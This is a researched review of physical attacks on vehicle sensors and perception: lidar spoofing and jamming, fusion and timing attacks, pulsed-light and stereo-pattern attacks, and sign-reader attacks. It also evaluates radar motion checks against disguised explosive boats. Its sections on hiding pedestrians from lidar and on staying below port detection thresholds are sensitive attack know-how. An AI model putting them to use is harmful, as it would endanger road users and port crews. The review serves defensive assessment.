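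On the VLP-16 lidar, the researchers injected more than 6,000 points from 2 to 10 m away and could arrange them in the shape of a car or a person. Earlier attackers had controlled about 200 points. A car close ahead normally produces about 2,000 points, so the new attack could reproduce its shape directly, without exploiting a weakness in the detector.

Individual points in the drawing were typically about 10 cm out of place, and the whole shape moved back and forth by about 35 cm between frames. If those movements are independent, a supposedly parked car would typically jump half a metre from one frame to the next. At ten frames a second, that looks like a speed of 5 m per second in constantly changing directions. A temporal consistency check could look for such jumps, though better timing equipment would presumably reduce them.

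Newer lidars make it much harder to draw a shape. Some vary the time between pulses at random, so an attacker who misjudges the timing by 100 nanoseconds puts the false point 15 m out of place. Others use *pulse fingerprinting*, in which the lidar sends pairs of pulses a particular gap apart and accepts only echoes with the same gap.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | False points injected | Could the attacker draw a chosen shape? |
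|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Predictable single pulses | 6,523 | Yes |
| VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | No |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | No |

These are physical measurements. The low figure for the OS1-32 is weak evidence about random timing, because the researchers did not have a laser of the right wavelength. The number of false points can also be misleading, since the 19,182 in the Horizon result formed a cloud with no recognisable shape.

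Sato and colleagues tested how detectors respond to such points by modelling the measured errors and adding false cars to recorded scenes. Five detector designs accepted the false car in 80 to 100% of cases without random timing, and in 16 to 34% on average with it. Current fingerprinting lowered the rate by only about three percentage points, because 100 correctly placed points are often enough for a detector to report a car.

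The detector's training data mattered as much as the lidar. One design accepted 10% of the randomised false cars when trained on one company's private data, and all of them when trained on the public nuScenes dataset. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from ten lidar points. This made it easy to fool with a false car, but it also made it harder to hide a real car from it, because a few remaining points were enough for detection. The trade-off between resisting false objects and resisting hidden ones therefore exists within a single sensor too.

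Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that is more feasible than putting a false object directly in front of the car. A false car appears further away and seems to be moving into the victim's path. The software that predicts other vehicles' movements projects the false car's motion forward, and the planner brakes hard to avoid a collision predicted a few seconds ahead. The false car has to move convincingly through many frames, so a check such as 3D-TC2, which compares each detection with recent history, has more chances to catch the attack when it starts.

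### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Hiding an object from lidar takes less precision than making a fake one appear. The attacker floods the sensor with so many pulses that almost every measurement in one direction becomes random. In an outdoor test by Sato and colleagues, this attack hid five real cars for more than ten seconds from the detector in Apollo, an open-source driving system. The detector missed the cars in all 100 frames, so a vote over several frames would have missed them too.

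The team then simulated a car approaching a stationary one at 40 km/h. With three of the four lidars they modelled, the moving car crashed in all ten runs if the attack began at least 18 m away. It never crashed with the fourth, the XT32, which uses fingerprinting. The detector still missed the stationary car in up to 32% of cases, but the tracker probably made up for these misses. If the misses were independent, five in a row would happen only about 0.3% of the time.

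In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on a private road. A person drove a lidar-equipped car at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane. The attack equipment stood at the roadside and tracked the car's lidar from up to 110 m away. Against the AT128, a lidar with fingerprinting, the researchers used a new attack that concentrated its pulses on the moments when the lidar was scanning the pedestrian.

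| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success at 60 km/h | Horizon: pedestrian detected without attack | AT128: attack success at 60 km/h | AT128: pedestrian detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
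| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The Horizon result is strong because the pedestrian stayed hidden for almost all of the three seconds the car takes to get from 70 m to 20 m at 60 km/h. The researchers give 20 m as the braking distance at that speed, excluding the driver's reaction time, so a car that detected the pedestrian only at 20 m would barely be able to stop.

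The AT128 result is convincing only at longer range. Between 20 and 30 m, the attack succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so much of the apparent success could be ordinary detection failure. The figures under 10 m are even harder to interpret, because the detector missed the pedestrian in 68% of frames without an attack, while the reported attack success was 27%.

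The researchers also injected a false wall into the view of a VLP-32c lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h. The wall had only about 250 points at a distance of 50 to 60 m but about 1,000 at 20 to 30 m, so it became much denser as the car approached. A real wall should already produce a consistent surface further away. A system could use this difference to detect the attack, but only if it allowed for how real point counts change with distance.

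A person drove in the high-speed tests, so the lidar errors could not cause a crash. The team ran separate tests with a small vehicle controlled by Autoware.AI. Without an attack, it stopped 7 m from an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car at no more than 5 km/h. At 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall. Both tests were physical and closed-loop, but the vehicle detected obstacles with lidar alone, so it had no camera data to check the lidar against.

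### Detecting a blinded lidar

More complex fingerprints would make these attacks harder, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If a lidar splits its power among *N* pulses for each measurement, its range falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*. Using four pulses instead of one would cut a 200 m range to 100 m. Random timing doesn't reduce range in this way, and Sato and colleagues recommend making the timing as random as possible.

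Another option is to detect the attack and slow down. The team that ran the road tests thinks detection shouldn't be difficult, because flooding produces a distinctive cloud of random points. Recovering the hidden scene is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that the false points look statistically like genuine ones and contain almost no information about the original shapes. Its method uses the full returning light signal, which lidars normally reduce to points.

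A camera could still detect the pedestrian, and a human driver would have no trouble seeing them, since the infrared laser is invisible to people. Whether the camera's detection makes the car brake depends on the fusion rule. If both sensors must agree, blinding the lidar is enough to prevent braking.

### One object that escapes both sensors

A rule that reports an object when either sensor detects it fails only if the attacker fools both sensors. Stickers can fool a camera but barely change the shape that lidar measures, and nobody had shown that a laser aimed at a lidar would also fool a camera's detector. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead changed an object's shape, which alters both the picture and the lidar points. They started with ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and used software to adjust each object's surface until the networks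 for both sensors failed to detect it. The attacker had full knowledge of those networks.

The evidence comes from four kinds of test:

- **Digital:** In recorded driving scenes, the altered objects escaped detection more than 91% of the time. Against fusion systems they weren't designed for, they succeeded about 75% of the time.
- **Physical, lidar only:** A lidar on a real car failed to detect a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames.
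- **Physical, both sensors:** In a miniature set-up, both sensors missed the object at 85 to 90% of 20 randomly chosen positions.
- **Simulated driving:** A car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

Twenty positions are too few for a precise estimate, since a result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62 to 97%. A miniature scene also cannot reproduce the distances, weather and vibration of a road. More frames wouldn't help in the lidar test, because the shape stays the same and the detector repeats its mistake. A cross-sensor check doesn't catch the mistake either, because the system detects nothing from any of the sensors.

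People do not make the same mistake. Cao and colleagues report that a user study found the object inconspicuous from a driver's position, but a driver who notices nothing odd about a worn traffic cone can still see the cone in the road.

The lidar still records points from the object, and the error occurs when a network interprets them. A simpler program that treated any raised cluster of points as an obstacle might detect the object, but the car would also brake for harmless litter. Separate emergency brakes that use radar or ultrasound could also help. Cao and colleagues doubt that they would be enough, and cite a study in which such systems on popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes. A plastic cone may also return only a weak radar echo.

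### When fusion spreads an error from one sensor

An attacker may not need to fool both sensors if the fusion step gives too much weight to the one that is fooled. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on networks that combine camera and lidar data to locate objects in three dimensions. A patch attached to a vehicle can make the combined network miss the vehicle, even though the patch targets only the camera and lidar supplies most of the information about distance and shape.

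A network that learns how to combine sensor data can come to depend on the camera in ways its designers did not intend. Designers could guard against this by running a lidar-only detector alongside the combined network and investigating any object that only the lidar-only detector finds. Cao and colleagues note that fusion with fixed rules is easier to inspect and lets designers build in safety rules, although learned fusion may be more accurate.

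Fixed rules can also be fooled, including the one that matches lidar and camera boxes by their overlap. Suppose a real car is 30 m away and an attacker adds false lidar points in the shape of an identical car at 25 m, along the same line of sight. The false car's image is 1.2 times as wide and as tall as the real one's, so the boxes can still overlap by 69%. A rule that requires 50% overlap would accept the match, and both sensors would then appear to support the wrong distance for the car. Khan and colleagues describe a published family of such attacks, called frustum attacks after the cone-like region of space that a camera box covers.

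The camera could estimate distance from the size of the box, but this works poorly because real cars differ in size by 20% or more. Comparing distances over time would be more useful, particularly if the false points jump back and forth by 35 cm. A check on overlap alone would miss these jumps because they are mainly along the line of sight and hardly change the overlap in the image.

### Measurements from different moments

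Cameras and lidars take measurements at different rates, so the software timestamps each measurement and pairs camera frames with lidar scans taken at close to the same time. Shahriar and colleagues developed an attack called DejaVu that disrupts this pairing by falsifying timestamps. In one example, a lidar scan taken at 163 milliseconds is stamped 183 milliseconds, so the software pairs it with a later camera frame. Both measurements are genuine, but they show the road at different moments.

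Even a short delay can have a large effect. If a lidar makes ten scans a second and another car is approaching at a relative speed of 20 m per second, using the previous scan puts that car 2 m from its true position. In recorded driving data, a delay of one lidar scan lowered the accuracy score for detecting cars by up to 88.5%, and a delay of three camera frames lowered the score for tracking cars by 73%. Such detection scores usually count a detection as wrong if its box is too far from the real object, and many boxes in these tests had shifted towards the objects' earlier positions, so the first figure doesn't mean that the system missed 88.5% of cars.

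Shahriar and colleagues also carried out the attack on a laboratory network built from car components and in a driving simulator, where it caused collisions and needless braking. They did not test it in a car on the road. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network or to one of its sensor computers, and someone with that access could probably do other damage. But timing errors can also occur without an attack, and earlier studies found that small accidental delays degrade fusion.

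PhyScout would miss small timing changes, according to Shahriar and colleagues, because the two views do not obviously conflict. PercepGuard would miss them too, because objects in a delayed scan still move plausibly. Digital signatures on the timing messages could stop an outsider from sending false ones, but not a compromised sensor computer that signs a false time itself. The car's own movement could also be used to detect a delay. If the car is turning at 20° a second, a delay of a tenth of a second rotates the lidar scan by 2° relative to the camera image. At 20 m, a wall or signpost would be 70 cm out of place, always in the direction expected from the delay. This test would not work while the car was stationary or driving steadily along a featureless road.

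### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A single camera can have the same problem within one picture. Many cameras use *high dynamic range* (HDR), which merges several exposures of different lengths to preserve detail in both the bright and dark areas of a scene. The method assumes that the lighting stays the same across the exposures.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed a pulsed lamp at eight kinds of camera to break that assumption. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, which can cause the merging software to produce a final picture that is too dark, too bright or low in contrast. In physical tests at 2 m in low light, half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 34% of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under a steady lamp.

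These figures overstate the attack's effect because they use a steady lamp as the baseline. In one set of Wyze measurements, the median brightness was 11.2 without a lamp, 68.2 with a steady lamp and 9.0 with the pulsed lamp. A frame as bright as one taken without a lamp would therefore count as more than 80% darker. The pulsed lamp did make the picture slightly darker than no lamp at all, which is odd for a bright light, but most of the measured difference comes from the steady lamp lighting up the scene.

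The pulsed lamp made the Wyze camera switch on its spotlight or infrared light in all ten trials. Steady and randomly flashing lamps never did, but they brightened the picture, which could have kept the spotlight off. Some cameras brightened the image in response to the pulses instead. The image from a camera that did not merge exposures also lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30% of frames, so merging isn't the only cause of the darkening.

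The test most relevant to driving used a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device, in a stationary car with the lamp 3 m away. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and the screen stopped showing the planned path. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m and was small in daylight. A car at 25 mph covers 10 m in less than a second, so it is unclear how much the attack would affect a moving car.

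The proposed defence compares exposures with each other. If the light is steady, a 50-millisecond exposure should collect eight times as much light as one of 6.25 milliseconds. If it collects 20 times as much, the light changed, and the camera can leave out the corrupted exposure. Domeke and colleagues tested such a check on simulated night scenes with three exposures. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases, rejected no clean ones, and reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. They did not install it in the commercial cameras. Ordinary LED lamps also flicker, so a camera in a city might have to discard many harmless exposures.

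### Stripes that change the apparent distance

A stereo system uses two cameras side by side to measure distance. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. If the cameras are a distance *B* apart and have a focal length of *f* pixels, a point that shifts by *d* pixels is at distance *Z* = *fB*/*d*.

With *f* = 1,000 and *B* = 0.3 m, a car 15 m away has a shift of 20 pixels. Suppose the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 15 cm, which is every 10 pixels at that distance. The stripes look alike, so the software may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other. The car then appears to be 10 m away if the mistake makes the shift 30 pixels, or 30 m away if it makes the shift 10 pixels.

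People can make a similar error in the *wallpaper illusion*. Someone looking at a repeating pattern matches one repeat in the left eye with a neighbouring repeat in the right, which makes the wall seem to move closer or further away. A driver has other clues to the distance of the car ahead, such as its size, its outline and where its wheels touch the road.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports physical tests of this weakness. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of the car appear close enough to trigger a response such as braking. They found the same problem with several sensors and depth-estimation methods. Fences and other regular structures can also cause the error without an attacker. The announcement gives no distances or success rates, and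 the team will present the full study in November 2026.

A check over time may not catch this error. If the software always matches each stripe with the same neighbour, the false distance in the example stays at two-thirds of the true distance throughout the approach. The car ahead appears to get closer smoothly, as a real car would, but at two-thirds of the true speed. Because distance and speed are wrong by the same proportion, the estimated time to collision is still correct. A system that brakes according to time would be less affected than one that brakes at a fixed distance. Lidar could expose the error by measuring 15 m where the stereo cameras report 10 m.

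For conventional software, the Florida team's defence recognises repeated patterns and prevents the software from choosing the wrong match. For neural networks, the team modified the models to respond differently to such patterns. The team tested these changes in simulation and with a real vehicle, but the announcement gives no figures for how well the changes worked.

### Combinations that still need testing

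The physical evidence covers only a few combinations of sensors. In the road tests, the vehicle that drove itself used lidar alone. Cao and colleagues tested their printed objects against a camera and lidar together only in miniature, and did not try to fool radar. Most of the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed test attacks on a single sensor, and only a few test attacks on a system with sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues stress that a false reading matters only if it survives fusion and the later stages of processing, so a successful attack on one sensor doesn't show that the whole car would fail. Their worked example of a lidar attack assumes that the car fuses lidar and camera data, and their survey excludes end-to-end driving models.

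The projected person is one of the cases that most need a test. An attacker could try to pass the cross-sensor check by adding lidar points where the projected body should be. The nearest experiment, a digital simulation by Khan and colleagues, combined infrared light aimed at a camera with false lidar points. The fusion software accepted the resulting false objects with high confidence. On a road, the two fakes would have to stay aligned while the car moved, and the lidar points would have to form a steady shape, which newer lidars make very difficult. A radar that found no echo could still contradict both fakes. Adding a false radar signal to the test would show how much protection a third sensor provides.

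## Simulation from recorded ship traffic: disguised boats and a check on their motion

Radar can expose a projected figure, but a disguised boat is physically present, and only the camera's label for it is wrong. Radar can't correct that label because its track shows how a vessel moves but not what kind of vessel it is. Reifschneider used recorded ship traffic to test whether movement alone could reveal an attack.

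### Attack boats that looked like fishing boats

On 12 June 2024, Houthi forces hit the cargo ship *Tutor* in the Red Sea with a small boat full of explosives. According to Cardash, in *Houthi USV WBIED attacks targeting merchant ships in the Red Sea, Yemen*, the boat was 5 to 7 m long, carried two mannequins and was probably a converted fishing skiff. The attack killed one crew member, and the ship later sank.

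A video described in TWZ's *First Look At Houthi Kamikaze Drone Boat That Struck Cargo Ship* shows three security guards watching the boat approach for about 30 seconds, one of them through binoculars, without firing. They may have taken it for a fishing boat, or they may have suspected an attack and hesitated to shoot at what looked like two people. Ambrey, a maritime security firm, made a similar point in its assessment of the attack, saying that dummies raise the threshold for using force. A disguise can therefore work without convincing anyone, as long as the doubt lasts until the boat arrives.

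An earlier case is better evidence that people can mistake such a boat for a harmless one. Fishermen in Yemen found a blue wooden boat adrift and dragged it ashore, where it lay among other fishing boats for a month. The villagers knew fishing boats well and could have examined this one closely, but they inspected it only because nobody had claimed it. They noticed wires coming out of a hole in the hull, and Cardash reports that bomb disposal technicians found at least 75 kg of explosives below the deck.

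Attacks with uncrewed boats have continued. UKMTO (2026), the British office that passes security warnings to merchant ships, confirmed one north of Muscat on 1 March 2026. Fox News' *Iran deploys explosive ‘suicide skiffs’ disguised as fishing boats* (2026) carries the claim that Iran disguises such boats as wooden fishing vessels, but the claim comes from the head of a drone company and is much weaker evidence. Ports are targets too. *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026), in The Maritime Executive, describes how American forces sent three uncrewed boats against a naval base at Bandar Abbas in July 2026.

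### Patches that hid boats but did not relabel them

An attacker might try to get a false label more cheaply by putting a printed patch on the hull. Reifschneider trained three detectors on photographs of vessels and digitally added square patches to pictures of attack boats. Each patch was typically about a third as wide as the shorter side of the detector's box around the boat.

When the attacker knew the detector or a closely related one, the patch hid 18 to 29% of the boats that the detector had found without it. Against a detector of a different design, it hid 5 to 8%. None of the 420 attempts made a detector label an attack boat as a harmless vessel. A radar presence check would catch the hidden boats.

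The 420 attempts reused the same few dozen pictures, with only 33 to 37 usable ones for each detector. If 35 independent pictures all resist an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 8%. Reifschneider also cites an experiment in which patches made a detector label cars as buses in more than 90% of trials. The failure of one kind of patch on boats is therefore weak evidence that relabelling a boat is impossible.

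Paint and dummies require no knowledge of the detector at all, and the rest of the study takes a successful disguise as given.

### Joining an attack to an ordinary voyage

No public recording exists of an attack boat's track, so Reifschneider constructed some. The raw material was a week of reports from the automatic identification system (AIS), through which vessels broadcast their position and type by radio. The reports came from the US coast in June 2023. The construction had four steps:

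1. Choose a place to protect, such as a berth, and find recorded vessels that came within 6 nautical miles (11 km) of it.
2. Keep a vessel's real track until it reaches a chosen distance from the target, between 0.5 and 12 nautical miles.
3. Replace the rest with a simulated attack run at a chosen speed, with small irregularities copied from real tracks.
4. Examine the track once a minute and record when a check first raises an alarm.

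The thresholds were set using only harmless traffic and were intended to flag about 5% of approaches. Tuning them on the simulated attacks would have made the checks look better than they were. The first part of each track is real, so any alarm before the simulated run begins must be false.

The motion would come from radar, whereas PercepGuard takes it from the camera under attack. An attacker who has painted the boat would therefore still have to steer it convincingly.

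### Speed and closing rate

One check looks at the boat's speed. The other looks at its *closing rate*, the rate at which its distance from the target is shrinking. If θ is the angle between the boat's course and the direct line to the target, then

closing rate = speed × cos θ.

A boat heading straight for a pier at 20 knots (20 nautical miles an hour) has a closing rate of 20 knots. If it keeps adjusting its course to stay 60° off the direction of the pier, it closes at 10 knots. A boat moving at right angles to the direction of the pier has a closing rate of zero at that moment, however fast it is going.

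Recreational boats often pass a berth quickly but seldom head straight for it at the same speed. Reifschneider could therefore set their closing-rate threshold at 10.9 knots, whereas the speed threshold had to be 21.9 knots to produce a similar number of false alarms. The table shows how the two checks performed on simulated attacks by boats labelled recreational that began their attack run within 4 nautical miles of the target.

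| Approach | Closing rate | Flagged by speed check | Flagged by closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 30 knots | 30 knots | 96% | 99% |
| Straight, 20 knots | 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| Straight, 15 knots | 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| Straight, 10 knots | 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| 60° to one side, 20 knots | 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| 70° to one side, 30 knots | 10 knots | 99% | 27% |

The low figures, around 12% and 27%, are mostly false alarms, in which the real boat's earlier movements had set off the check or would have done so without an attack. The speed check therefore detects almost nothing on a straight run at 15 or 20 knots.

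The high figures follow almost directly from the set-up, since a straight run at 15 knots must exceed a closing-rate threshold of 10.9. The threshold is more informative, because it shows that ordinary recreational boats in these recordings approached a berth slowly enough for a direct attack at 15 knots to stand out.

The camera's label contributed less than the name "class-motion check" suggests. With a single closing-rate threshold of 14.1 knots for every type of vessel, the check still flagged 91% of the 15-knot runs and 90% of the 20-knot runs. Knowing where the target was mattered much more. Statistical models that weighed many features of the track together did worse than the single threshold, and the best of them flagged about 80% of these runs. A steady, straight run at 20 knots is normal by most measures, and these may have outweighed its unusual closing rate.

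### What the attacker gives up

An attacker who knows both thresholds can stay below them, but only by arriving later. The simulated runs end 0.3 nautical miles from the target, so an attack that starts 6 nautical miles away covers 5.7. That takes 31 minutes at a closing rate of 10.9 knots, compared with 11 minutes for a straight run at 30 knots. Going faster at a wider angle doesn't shorten the trip, because arrival time depends only on the closing rate.

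Those 20 extra minutes help only a defender who has a reason other than the motion checks to look at the boat, such as a patrol that hails every small craft within 6 nautical miles. A guard who waits for an alarm would not benefit, because the boat has stayed below both thresholds and the checks won't trigger one.

The attacker can also delay the suspicious movement until the end. In one set of runs, the boat approached at 20 knots, heading 60° to one side of the target, then turned straight for it at 1 nautical mile. The closing-rate check flagged 93% of these runs, but the median warning from either check was only half a minute. With a 30-knot final approach that began at 2 nautical miles, the median warning was a little over a minute.

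A boat that behaves normally until it is 1 nautical mile away and then accelerates to 42 or 45 knots arrives in less than a minute. Both checks flagged every such run, but the median warning time was zero. A 100% detection rate doesn't help a port if the alarm sounds only when the boat arrives. A straight 30-knot run from 6 nautical miles gave about nine minutes' warning.

### About 25 false flags a day

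Counting an alarm from either check as a flag, the two checks wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches. The rate for recreational craft was 12.3% (31 of 253), which is more relevant because a fast attack boat would most plausibly pass as a recreational one.

Suppose a port has 200 recreational approaches a day. At a false-flag rate of 12.3%, the checks would wrongly flag about 25 boats a day, or 9,000 a year. Because the test included only 253 approaches, the true daily number could be anywhere from about 18 to 34. If the port suffers one attack a year and the checks catch 94% of direct attacks, a flagged boat is still almost certainly innocent. Its chance of being hostile is about one in 9,500, nearly eight times the one in 73,000 chance before the flag.

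The same checks would be more useful in a war zone. With one attack a week and the same traffic, about one flag in 180 would mark a real attack.

Raising the thresholds would reduce false alarms but let faster attacks through. To limit false alarms to one a week, the port would need a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 4,200 independent harmless approaches with no false alarms, more than 16 times as many approaches as the study had for recreational craft.

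It would probably be better to use a flag to prompt an easy second look, for instance with a thermal camera that can tell a living crew from dummies. Suppose the second look clears 99% of harmless boats and wrongly clears 10% of attack boats. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, false flags fall from 25 a day to one every four days, and the port still catches about 85% of direct attacks. A second look through the ordinary camera would help much less because it would show the same hull and dummies.

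### From transponders to a real harbour

The simulation used AIS reports in place of radar tracks, and real radar data is messier. Radar can lose a small boat among the waves, split one track into two or show an echo where there is no object. The system must also match each radar track to the right boat in the camera image, which is difficult in a crowded harbour. If it swaps two boats, it could apply the threshold for a yacht to a ferry.

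Small craft don't have to carry a transponder, so the recordings leave out many of the boats that a port would need to distinguish from attackers. If those boats move differently, the false-alarm rate will change. The data also cover only one week in June, and other seasons and harbours may need different thresholds. But radar could report a boat's position more often than AIS does. With typical AIS gaps of about three minutes, the checks caught 10 to 14 percentage points fewer of the runs that started at 12 nautical miles.

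The simulated boats changed speed instantly and then held it, whereas a real attacker might accelerate gradually or weave. Many runs were also variations on the same voyages. For instance, the 121 runs at speeds typical of each class, starting within 4 nautical miles, came from only 56 trips.

Nobody has tested the system at sea. The study used only 261 images of attack boats and never measured how often a physical disguise fools the camera. It is also a preprint with a single author. Reifschneider presents the results as a way to compare checks and decide what to test next, and warns against treating them as estimates of performance in the field.

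### Decoys in space and in the air

Missile defence has had the same problem for longer. After its engines burn out, a long-range missile can release its warhead along with decoys, such as balloons with a metallic coating. An attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy, much as an attack boat can look like a fishing boat.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concludes that decoys can effectively imitate a warhead's radar, infrared and visible signatures, so using several sensors may not expose the balloons. Tracking their motion doesn't help in space either, because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path when there is almost no air to slow them. This part of the flight lasts 20 to 30 minutes.

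A warhead and a lightweight decoy separate when they enter the atmosphere. Air resistance depends on an object's shape and speed, but the slowing it causes also depends on mass. A balloon with the same shape as a warhead and a hundredth of its mass slows down 100 times as sharply at first. A lightweight decoy cannot pass a check for this difference in motion, but the check comes late because the warhead is then less than a minute from its target.

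An attacker can pass this check too. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes heavily shielded decoys built to re-enter convincingly, and light ones with small rockets that push them down through the upper atmosphere. These methods add weight and complexity, whereas the disguised boat loses time.

The American Physical Society points out that firing more interceptors doesn't help if none can tell the warhead from the balloons. The American system for intercepting long-range missiles in space hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. Those tests provide little evidence of how well it handles realistic decoys. When a test included decoys at all, its designers made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference.

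## Deployed systems: tests on cars on sale and accident investigations

Missile test designers have mostly chosen the decoys themselves. Many studies of attacks on road-sign readers have a similar weakness, because the same researchers chose both the attack and the detector. Cars on sale provide a harder test. Researchers can rent one and try a published attack on it without knowing its software, but they learn only what the dashboard displays and how the car moves. Accident investigators can often read a car's recorded data, but only after a serious crash.

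### Three published attacks on four production cars

For their study of commercial sign readers, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to name the four, but they list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Earlier researchers had each tried attacks on sign readers in at most one car model.

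The team selected three attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) that use printed patterns to hide a sign. In the original papers, all three had also worked against detectors they were not designed for. No code had been released for any of them, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. The rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time against the detectors used to design them, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

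The team made each attack in two versions, one designed on YOLO version 5 and the other on Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different structure. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both, which gave five car-sign pairings. Three attacks in two versions against five pairings make 30 combinations, and the team ran each three times.

| Attack | Success against unfamiliar detectors in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
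|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Every combination worked in all three runs or in none. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the same car, the only one that could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs. That car still read the altered speed-limit signs correctly. FTE had transferred best in the original papers, and its designers had reported success against an unnamed car, but it fooled none of these four. Success against research detectors was a poor predictor of success against products.

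The overall figure of 6.67% is a share of combinations, not the chance that a particular car misses a sign. In these tests, the vulnerable car missed the stop sign every time under either of two attacks, and the other three cars never missed a sign.

Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of a single combination precisely. An attack that failed all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 runs, so it is unlikely that many of them have high success rates. Map data can't explain the failures, because no map would include a sign that researchers had put up on a car park roof for an afternoon.

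For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons with no other traffic. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m to a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the sign reader has five times as long to detect it. If the reader had one independent chance each second to detect the sign, and the attack had a 90% chance of defeating each one, the attack would hide the sign on about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and about 62% at 25 mph. The same stickers might therefore work more often at normal street speeds, unless vibration or blur disrupted the pattern.

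Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. To get this figure, they added up the sales of all five candidate brands, though they tested cars from only four. They also assumed that each brand's other models have the same sign reader as the one they tested, which may not be true.

### How long a car remembers a sign

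To test the cars' memory, the team parked each one, showed it an ordinary roadside sign for one or three seconds, and then removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still had the reading stored in every trial, even a minute after a one-second showing. When these cars passed the empty spot, the dashboard stopped showing a stop sign or started showing a new speed limit.

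These cars appear to store a sign's position along with its type, and to clear the record when they pass that position. Storing the sign helps in ordinary traffic, where a lorry can block the camera's view of a sign that still applies.

It also makes showing a false sign more likely to work than hiding a real one, since the system stores a sign after a single brief reading. The team didn't try showing a sign for less than one second, so a briefer showing might also work.

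They estimated the size of this effect by filming printed attacks outdoors and applying their formula for sign memory. Against six research detectors that the attackers had not used, the three hiding attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average. With sign memory included, the estimated success rate was 12.6% of approaches.

SIB can either hide a sign or create a false one. When the team averaged results over frames, hiding a sign worked about three times as well as creating a false one against the detector used to design SIB. When the team included memory, hiding succeeded on 45% of approaches and the false sign on 88%. Against detectors not used to design SIB, the rates were 12% and 64%. The team calculated these figures from filmed signs, because it tried only hiding attacks on the four cars.

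Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs may be a major reason for the attacks' low success rate. But memory doesn't explain which car the attacks fooled. That car had long-term sign memory, and the only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader. The sticker presumably kept the vulnerable car from detecting the sign at any point in its approach, so the car had no reading to store.

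Because a car stores the signs it detects, a defence against attacks that hide a sign needs to restore it only once per approach, while a defence against false signs must work at every moment. A car could require a sign to stay in view for longer before storing it, but it might then miss a real sign that comes into view late from behind a parked van.

A driver may have little chance to check the reading, because all three cars that read speed limits displayed the new limit only when they were halfway past the sign.

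### Signs and figures that last a fraction of a second

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, showed how briefly a false object can appear and still affect a commercial product. They tested the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver, and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's driver-assistance computer. In one test, they added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The Tesla also braked for a projected image of a person, and the Mobileye reported false speed limits from projected and displayed signs.

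Published accounts disagree about how long an image must be shown to fool the Tesla. Nassi and colleagues say that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds stopped the car. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla and 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye device. The 420 milliseconds is the time needed to fool the Tesla *reliably*, so 125 milliseconds may have worked on it only some of the time.

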